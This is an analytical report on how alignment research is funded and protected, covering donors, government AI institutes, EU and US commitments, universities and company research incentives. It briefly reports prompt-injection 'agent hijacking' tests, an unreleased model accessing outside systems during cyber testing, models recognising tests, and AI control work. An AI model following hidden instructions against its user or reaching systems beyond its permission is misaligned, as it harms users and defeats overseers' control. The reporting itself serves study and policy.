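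FTX's grantees lost their funder without notice when it went bankrupt, while MacArthur was solvent and gave its grantees plenty of notice before it left. MacArthur's departure is more relevant to Coefficient Giving, which, like MacArthur, supports many causes and compares them with one another. Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2023 that if good projects on catastrophic risks became scarce, it would have to choose between lowering its standards and moving the money elsewhere. A donor that thinks this way could stop funding alignment because the research seemed to be failing, or because it had succeeded well enough.

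Long grants partly protect organizations when funding falls. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. But Coefficient Giving has made most of its largest grants for catastrophic risks in 2026, so many of them will come up for renewal at around the same time. If its finances were poor in 2028 or 2029, a large part of the field would be affected at once.

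### Why new donors may not spread the risk

Much of the money that alignment researchers now hope for comes from shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares. The co-founders haven't promised all of that money to alignment, and because the pledge is a percentage of their wealth, it will be worth less if the shares fall.

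Older donors have some of the same exposure. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors in its $124 million round in 2021. Tallinn and Moskovitz back three of the funders on Manifund's list, Schmidt backs a fourth, and the research centre, now called Macroscopic, is another. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, these five funders account for about 80% of the list's projected giving for 2026. Most of these donors have other wealth, but Moskovitz's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent, might fall in the same crash because Meta has also invested heavily in AI.

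Having several funders protects a laboratory less when one event can remove them all. Suppose a laboratory has three funders, each with an independent 30% chance of leaving over some period. The chance that all three leave is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the laboratory has about a 97% chance of keeping at least one. If there is also a 20% chance of a market crash that removes all three at once, the chance of keeping at least one falls to 0.8 × 0.973, or about 78%.

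| Situation | Chance of keeping at least one of three funders |
|---|---|
| Each leaves independently with probability 0.3 | 97% |
| Each leaves independently with probability 0.44 | 91% |
| Each leaves with probability 0.3, and a 20% shock removes all three | 78% |
| The same, but the shock can't affect one of the three | 92% |

Part of the fall from 97% to 78% occurs because the possibility of a crash raises each funder's chance of leaving to 0.44. If the three still left independently, the laboratory would keep at least one funder 91% of the time. The remaining drop of nearly 14 percentage points comes from all three leaving at once in a crash.

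The probabilities are invented. The assumed shock is also harsher than the one in 2022, when Open Philanthropy lost half its assets, paused briefly and went on giving. Donors can also protect themselves by selling shares early, as Moskovitz has gradually done with Meta. But the calculation counts a laboratory as safe if it keeps any funder, even one that pays for only a tenth of its work.

Finding more donors of the same kind would hardly help. Even if the laboratory had a hundred, it would lose all of them in a crash, so its chance of keeping a funder could never exceed 80%. Replacing one of its original three with a funder whose money doesn't depend on AI shares would raise the chance to 92%.

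## Do government bodies, laws and universities protect a line of research?

Governments and universities are obvious sources of funding that doesn't depend on the value of AI shares. They can also give a line of research an institutional base that outlasts a donor's interest. How well that base protects the research depends on how hard it is to remove and what exactly it protects.

### Five kinds of anchor

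The table ranks five anchors, from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

| Anchor | What it takes to remove it | What it protects best | What can change anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision, as when a minister sets up an institute | Another decision by the minister or a successor | A name | Budget, staff and mission |
| Yearly budget line | Legislators provide no money next year | An office and its payroll | What the staff work on |
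| Multi-year grant | The funder cancels it early or lets it expire | One project and its staff | Whether a second grant follows |
| Statute | Legislators pass a new law | A name and a list of duties | Money, leadership and the quality of the work |
| Endowed post | A university breaks or renegotiates the terms of a gift | A professor's salary | What the professor studies |

This ranking is rough, because some protections lapse if nobody acts and others don't. A budget line disappears unless legislators renew it, while a statute stays in force until they repeal it. This may be why Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies created by Congress were much safer from closure, while a separate budget line made no clear difference. Grants eventually expire, and although they are usually awkward to cancel, the US government ended thousands of research grants partway through in 2025.

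Only the grant protects a particular research question, and it does so for just a few years. The other four protect a body, a duty or a person, so the research can change completely even if the protection remains.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute by executive decision. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes the British one as a research organisation inside the science department. No statute requires it to exist. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and grew out of an order by President Joe Biden that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. By early 2025 either government could have abolished its institute without asking legislators. Neither did,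 but the two institutes have fared very differently since.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute | Part of NIST, with bills before Congress to give it a statute |
| Yearly budget | Roughly £60 million | Up to $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with no permanent director since July 2026 |
| Name | AI Security Institute since February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026 |
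| Mission since the first renaming | Serious risks that affect security | Voluntary standards, and tests for national security risks |
| Published research | Continues | Stopped in 2026 |

The British budget figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of its counterpart's budget.

When the British government renamed its institute, it said that the staff would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. Despite the new name, the institute's alignment research increased. Before the change, it had mostly published tests of AI models, along with Inspect, a free software tool for running them. In May 2025 some of its researchers published an outline of how debate between models, a form of scalable oversight, might help to show that a system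 is safe. Two months later the institute opened the Alignment Project.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, about twice its yearly budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. The pledges came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing, and ministers presented the funding as protection against cyber, biological and other AI-enabled attacks. Teams that test models for those dangers therefore have a better claim on the new money than theorists do.

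Some of the UK AI Security Institute's existing grants have little to do with alignment. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes awards of up to £200,000 each for research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other services come to rely on AI.

The institute's main weakness is that it depends on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to demand access to their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder.

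### The American centre keeps its budget

American officials changed their institute's purpose more thoroughly. The renamed centre was to be the AI industry's main contact in government, develop voluntary standards, and look for dangers in both American and foreign systems.

At least one line of work continued through the first change of name. In January 2025 the institute published tests of agent hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or email so that an AI agent reading it will act against its user. New attacks devised with help from British colleagues raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. That September, under its new name, the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The centre was still studying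 the same problem, but its results now also served as an argument for buying American models.

In 2026 the centre stopped publishing its research. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the reports on models had suddenly stopped. The centre also lost two directors. The administration hired the first in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has also been acting director since.

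In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited in the spring to help manage the centre. Critics told ABC News that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

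The centre's $10 million budget for 2026 matched the previous two years, according to Granted's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. It had the same allocation under Biden's safety mission and Trump's security mission, whether or not it was publishing, so the budget line protected the office without protecting its research.

The wording of the 2026 budget agreement protected the centre less than it protected NIST's other AI work. As Federal Budget IQ quotes it, the agreement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million of that for the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend very little through the centre and still comply. Kratsios had told Congress that same month that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

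In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Authorising a sum only permits Congress to provide it, and Congress may provide much less, as it did for Project BioShield.

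The centre also appears in the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* and in a larger draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would also override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious, and the dispute could delay the centre's legal status.

### What was maintained, and why anchoring doesn't explain it

In Britain, the institute maintained its work on evaluations and safeguards and expanded its alignment research, but its remit no longer covers bias. In the United States, a narrower programme on security and standards succeeded the broad study of AI safety. The centre's evaluations continued at least into late 2025. Because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders can't tell whether the work has ended or continues unpublished, and other researchers can't build on it in either case.

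Anchoring can't explain why the British institute has a better record than the American centre. Both began with the weakest kind of anchor, lived through a change of governing party, and dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other. If anything, the American centre was closer to having a statute. The British institute had several times the money, a large technical staff and ministers who wanted it to succeed. Any of these could explain the difference, but two cases are too few to separate their effects. Ministers' support is itself a form of political attention, so an institute that relies on it will be vulnerable when they lose interest.

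### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment grants are the clearest example of a government protecting particular research questions. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and as more partners joined, it grew to over £27 million by the time it made its first awards. It supported just over 60 projects, so the average grant was about £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a year or two. The institute offered most projects between £50,000 and £1 million, with more possible in special cases. It also offered computing power and expert advice. The four projects that the Canadian partner supports run for a year.

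The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* set out two problems, and applicants had to address one of them. The first is how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first covers monitoring and control of models that nobody fully trusts. The second covers most of the rest of alignment research, including parts that interest few other funders. The institute invited proposals from complexity theory, game theory, cryptography, learning theory, cognitive science, interpretability and test design.

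A complexity theorist is unlikely to produce anything a ministry can use within a year, so this was a patient choice for a government. The government also wanted to help the British economy, and argued that solving alignment would make people trust AI and adopt it sooner.

The fund is a government programme, but it is not fully independent of the AI industry. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, whose £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The institute also tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that these companies chose the projects, but if AI share prices collapsed, several contributors might drop out of the next funding round at once.

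The institute has said that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, yet the government has promised it another £120 million. An institute can thus become more secure even when its best-known alignment programme has no successor. The 60 projects are safe until their grants run out, when their researchers will have to look for money again.

### Duties and promises

Governments can also create demand for research by requiring companies to do things that depend on it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

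In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a system. It calls for companies to test for these with state-of-the-art methods, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. Companies must generally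 bring in outside evaluators too, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe.

American companies have made looser promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). This standard is close to a definition of alignment.

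In December the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026 each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce how it will introduce what the White House calls controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The stated aim is to keep models out of computer systems they aren't supposed to enter. Minimum standards for the controls are due by the end of January 2027, when a committee of each company's board should also aim to meet and review compliance.

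The accord is weaker than any anchor in the ranking because a company can abandon it without anyone's permission. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. ABC News adds that the administration hasn't said how it will check what the companies do.

The EU code and the accord also favour some research agendas over others. The assessments in the table below are judgements based on the wording of the two texts, because neither has been in force long enough for its effects to show up in research budgets.

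| Agenda | Demand from the EU code | Demand from the White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Strong; tests are compulsory | Strong; auditors need tests |
| Safeguards against misuse | Strong | Some, through internal controls |
| Training methods | Some; the code lists training a model to refuse requests | Some, if an audit finds unintended behaviour |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Weak, but could grow | Weak, but could grow |
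| Scalable oversight | Weak | Weak |
| Formal guarantees | Weak; the code mentions them as one option | None |
| Agent foundations | None | None |

Interpretability could gain if test results become useless because models can recognise the tests. Auditors would then need other evidence, possibly from inside the model. Agent foundations can't benefit in this way, because its researchers are trying to understand systems that don't exist yet, while regulators and auditors must decide about models that companies want to release soon.

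Demand for testing doesn't necessarily create demand for research, even research on evaluations. An auditor could satisfy the accord by running last year's tests on this year's model. The phrase "state of the art" in the European code should help researchers more, because the tests that companies must run will change as people invent better ones, though the code doesn't fund that work.

### Why Oxford's centre closed and Berkeley's didn't

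Universities have supported obscure subjects for centuries, so they should suit agendas that regulators ignore, but they don't guarantee a research centre's survival. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the best-known university centre to work on AI risk, closed on 16 April 2024, when political attention to AI's dangers was still fairly high and the institute had rich supporters.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Its staff wrote about many risks to humanity. Some worked directly on alignment, including how to shut down a learning system that might resist and how to test whether language models repeat common falsehoods. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised the institute around £13 million over three years.

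The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. Its closing statement says the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is only the institute's account. Its relations with the university had been poor for years, and probably got worse in January 2023, when a racist email that its director, Nick Bostrom, had written in the 1990s became public. But the hiring freeze began before the email came out, and donors who were willing to pay could not get it lifted.

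The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, had the same main donor. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million when the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016, and $11.4 million more in 2021, each over five years. Its early work included "assistance games", a mathematical model in which a machine doesn't know what a person wants and has to learn it from the person's actions. The centre was still holding its annual workshop in 2025, a year after Oxford closed its counterpart.

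Several of the Berkeley centre's senior people were professors in a large engineering department, where they taught, supervised doctoral students and had permanent posts, while most of the Oxford centre's researchers were on fixed-term contracts that the faculty had to approve. If the Berkeley centre had lost its grants, Russell would still have had a salary and students. The comparison suggests that a university's name protects a line of research very little, while permanent posts in an ordinary department protect it a good deal. But comparing two centres can't rule out other explanations, such as personality or engineers being more comfortable with AI research.

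Russell holds an endowed chair in engineering. Its donors weren't thinking of alignment, and he had been a leading AI researcher for decades before he made safety his main subject. The chair gave him the freedom to change direction, and its next holder will be just as free to choose another subject, such as robotics.

Several lines of research that began at Oxford's institute also survived its closure. Its AI governance programme had already left to become a separate nonprofit in 2021, and work on honesty in language models continued elsewhere.

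### Do anchors freeze early ideas?

Some researchers may be glad that so few laws and institutions protect particular lines of alignment research. The field is young, and many of its early ideas have turned out to matter less than people expected. If a law had fixed a research programme in 2016, the government might still be paying for studies of game-playing agents, because few people then expected language models to become the main concern. Governments can keep paying for an early choice for a long time, as with the BioWatch detectors and the climate programme's costly satellites.

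AI policy already shows the danger of writing specific numbers into law. The AI Act presumes that a model is risky enough for the stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That was a sensible rule of thumb when legislators chose it in 2023, but developers have since found ways to make models more capable with less training, so it is now a less accurate measure of risk. The American bill would cap how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte tried to remove the cap and admitted that he didn't know what the right number was. If Congress passes the bill with the cap, changing the number will take another law.

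Defenders of anchoring can reply that a law may specify a problem without specifying the method for solving it. The phrase "state of the art" in the European code leaves the method open, and the Commission can revise the code without reopening the Act. The two problems that the Alignment Project set its applicants are broad enough to include methods that nobody has thought of yet. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists adaptability among the aims of its funding. Unanchored research can also stagnate, since people who must win a new grant every year tend to propose whatever won last year.

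The reply is convincing about methods, but the same loose arrangements that let British researchers take up debate and complexity theory also let American officials change their centre's mission and stop its reports. A legal duty to publish test results would have helped the American centre more in 2026 than a longer list of approved tests, and it wouldn't have tied anyone to a method.

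## Does company demand keep a line of research alive, and does it change it?

AI companies have reasons to pay for some alignment research whatever legislators are discussing. A chatbot that misreads requests or insults people loses customers. A company facing a lawsuit or a regulator will want to show that it tested its model properly. Managers also need evidence to decide, before each release, whether a model is safe enough.

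*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank IAPS, groups companies' motives for safety research into usefulness, regulation and reputation. Usefulness should be the most dependable motive when politicians lose interest. Reputation depends partly on what worries the public, while a law creates work for as long as regulators enforce it. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its safety practices match new requirements in California and the European Union.

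### How a safety idea became a production method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the clearest case of a safety idea that companies adopted for commercial reasons. Paul Christiano and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, described it in 2017 as a way to teach a system a goal that nobody could write as a formula. People pick the better of two outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each output. If output A scores d points more than output B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original system to produce higher-scoring outputs.

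The first experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used video games and simulated robots. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its large language model GPT-3 and found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Companies could please their users more with a far smaller model, so they had a reason to pay for RLHF even if they did not care about alignment. Everyday training work of this kind now employs more people than any other alignment agenda.

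But the commercial version leaves out a large part of the original problem. RLHF teaches a model to produce what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Delaney and colleagues describe chatbots that claim to share a user's opinions and are more likely to repeat common misconceptions when the user seems less educated. The difficulty grows as models take on tasks that raters can't judge.

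Researchers have proposed other methods for those tasks, including debate between two models and iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team. The person then works with copies of the stronger model, and the process repeats. Delaney and colleagues put these methods in the same category as RLHF, but expected companies to favour RLHF because its benefits come sooner and are more certain. Arb Research's staff estimates for 2025 show a similar imbalance between everyday training and scalable oversight.

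### What companies publish

Delaney and colleagues also counted the papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to a single category. The last column of the table summarizes their analysis of what a company stands to gain.

| Approach | Papers | Benefit to a company |
|---|---|---|
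| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful models and fewer embarrassing answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect; may help engineers design models, and attracts talented staff |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Small; limits on planning could make agents less useful |
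| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design, including formal guarantees and agent foundations | 2 | Very little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety arguments |
| Model organisms, or models that researchers train to misbehave | 1 | Little; findings could invite regulation or liability |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | Useful as agents spread, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
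| Control of models that nobody fully trusts | 0 | A company could use a model despite doubts about it |

The top four categories account for 86% of the papers, and all of them except interpretability have an obvious commercial use. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

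The zeros may be undercounts. The search relied partly on words in titles and usually required the first author to work at one of the companies, so it missed DeepMind's work on how groups of agents cooperate.

The study forecast that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and two years later they seem to have done so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in closed environments during research and closely monitoring the models its own staff use. Redwood Research had set out the control agenda three years earlier, largely with philanthropic money. Company demand helped sustain control research only after donors had paid for the uncertain early stage.

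The forecast for model organisms looks less accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected them to stay unattractive to companies, and in 2024 the work did look like a legal liability. But the European code of practice now lists model organisms among the state-of-the-art ways to test a model, so companies have a legal reason to do that work.

### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample and defined safety much more broadly, including ethics, bias and harm from products already on sale. Strauss and colleagues collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out those about safety and reliability. Five companies (the three above plus Meta and Microsoft) contributed to 383 of these, and six American universities contributed to 795.

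The study divided credit for joint papers and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities had come to do almost all of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues present this concentration as a problem, but it is mostly good news for the survival of alignment research, since alignment and evaluations are the topics that gained. Company papers also have more influence. Across all generative AI research, they averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

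The study also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table below divides the study's counts by each group's total number of papers, because the universities published more than twice as many.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
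| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The rates fit the idea that companies study what bothers their customers. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and invented facts and broken code are errors a customer notices. Companies wrote about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, at about a third of the universities' rate. However, companies and universities wrote about flattery and persuasion at about the same very low rate. None of the papers covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

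The numbers are small, and the search was crude. Even for accuracy, the companies' rate is based on only 24 papers. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients.

Companies rely heavily on moderation and filtering in their products, but only four papers in the collection dealt with them, probably because companies do this research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues make the same point about robustness, because a paper on how a defence works can help people defeat it. Paper counts may therefore be least reliable for some of the research that companies need most.

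### Did the work last through 2025?

The demand explanation predicts that companies would have kept up their safety research in 2025, when governments paid little attention to AI's dangers. Strauss and colleagues' data stop in March of that year, but Finke's count, from January 2026, includes later work. It covers 59 OpenAI posts published between 2016 and 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model sorted them by title. The estimated share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

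The two rises fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence because they span several years and so show little about 2025 alone. Companies also don't publish most of their research on making their best models more capable, so the share of published work that concerns safety can change when a company publishes more or less of its other research. The fall at Anthropic may be partly due to the safety posts missing from the count.

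A wider comparison of companies is less encouraging. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to early June. The existential safety grades cover a company's strategy for very advanced AI, monitoring of its own models, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind received D, and the other six failed. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

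All nine companies need models that follow instructions, so demand for usable products can't be enough to produce safety research. One reason may be that good methods are easy to copy. A company that wants RLHF can read the papers, hire people who have used it, and leave developing its successor to others.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's best-known experiment used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

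A downturn can't explain this, because political attention to AI's dangers was still fairly high and OpenAI was growing quickly. The team lost its leaders, but its work was also unlikely to improve a product soon, so it was a poor fit for the kind of demand that had led companies to use RLHF in their products.

The promise was also smaller than "a fifth of the company's computing power" suggests, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total in 2024, 5% in 2025 and little more than 1% by 2027.

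Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, moved to Anthropic and said he would continue working there on using AI to help with safety research. By the definitions in political science, the end of the team was a termination at OpenAI, but its research agenda continued at a competitor.

Gan's economic model shows why such promises are hard to keep. In the model, a company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes a starting split of 50%, 5% and 45%, but whatever the split, a larger share for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Anthropic describes its own computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and has usually had less of it than it could use. Rising sales therefore help pay safety researchers' salaries but also bring in more customers who compete with them for chips.

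This makes a safety team's share easier to remove than any of the institutional anchors. Managers can shrink it through ordinary scheduling, without announcing it. Even with access to a company's records, outsiders would struggle to check whether the company had kept to a promised share, because the boundary between safety and capability research is unclear, and RLHF, for example, would have counted as both.

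### Results and models that outsiders can't see

A company can also continue a line of research but publish less of it, which leaves researchers elsewhere with fewer results to use. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They say the likely reasons are that DeepMind was withholding results from competitors and shifting its focus from research to a product, Gemini.

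A company may have good reason to keep safety techniques secret from attackers or foreign governments, and some researchers never get round to writing a paper. Either way, people outside the company can't build on the result or discover that it is wrong.

Outside researchers also have trouble getting data. Companies hold the usage records, incident reports and training details for their models. The access they sell usually doesn't show a model's internals, and universities that work with them may need their approval to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data needed to study their products and also fund much of the research, even though the findings could lead to regulation of those companies.

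Evaluations are especially vulnerable to this conflict of interest, because a company gains from tests that look demanding but are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues note that paying an outside firm to design the tests only partly solves the problem, since the firm may win more business if its tests are lenient. They recommend that governments and donors support evaluations however much companies spend on them. Otherwise, commercial demand could keep research on evaluations active but make it less informative.

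Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to data from products in use. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part would get some legal protection, because the data could otherwise help people sue them.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI began to need safety research for decisions about its own training runs. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

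OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

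By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release. If OpenAI keeps to this, it will need research on evaluations, monitoring and containment for as long as it trains new models. Interpretability could benefit too, if reviewers want to know why a model behaved well in a test.

The immediate cause was a failure inside the company, which supports the view that commercial demand can arise without politicians. But political attention was also high in 2026, so it may have contributed.

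OpenAI also writes these rules and can change them. In July the Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases because competitors might not stop. If a company can go ahead with a weak safety case, it has less reason to pay for research that would strengthen it.

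### Have companies narrowed the problem?

Critics accuse companies of keeping the word "safety" while narrowing what it covers, but they disagree about what has been dropped. Some say it is research on the people AI already affects. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of race in AI research that draws on 69,290 conference papers, starts from the view that companies' safety frameworks define what counts as safety in policy, and that published research usually applies this definition. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be fixed before release, instead of measuring whether a product in use treats some groups worse than others.

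Other critics think companies neglect future systems. Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to the emphasis on interpretability and on reading a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that speculative, long-term work will always struggle inside a company against projects that are easier to sell. Only two papers in Delaney and colleagues' set of 80 are on safety by design, which suggests that such work does struggle.

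A company could satisfy one group of critics and do nothing for the other. More research on bias in hiring tools, for example, wouldn't help anyone supervise a superhuman system. Commercial pressure is only one cause of the narrowing. Strauss and colleagues trace the focus on the model itself partly to ideas about threats to human survival, which many alignment researchers held before companies sold chatbots.

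Defenders of company research reply that only developers can test a method on the strongest models. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI could have studied the unreleased model that led to the August pause. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that industry research was rigorous or neutral, but the study also stresses the value of companies' data and skilled researchers.

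This reply is strong for control and for tests of dangerous abilities, where results from last year's model may not apply to this year's. It is weaker for interpretability, which Delaney and colleagues think suits universities because researchers can improve the techniques on smaller models. Agent foundations research doesn't need a model. The developers' advantage is also partly their own choice, since they already let Britain's AI Security Institute test some of their systems and could admit more outsiders.

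Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's products will keep working when people can no longer check a model's answers. If they do, companies will have paid for a large part of the solution for their own reasons. If they don't, the first failures may be answers that look right to raters and customers, so nobody would complain and companies would have little commercial reason to pay for anything better.

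## Do researchers stay when the money or the attention goes?

Charles David Keeling kept measuring carbon dioxide through decades of funding trouble, but he ran his own programme and had a university's support. Most people in a laboratory have neither advantage. The best evidence on what happens to them comes from American biomedical research, where economists have used tax records to track laboratory staff.

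### What a late grant does to a laboratory

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the lead scientist has to apply to renew it. Sometimes the application succeeds but the money comes late. About a fifth of the renewed grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and the median gap among those was 88 days.

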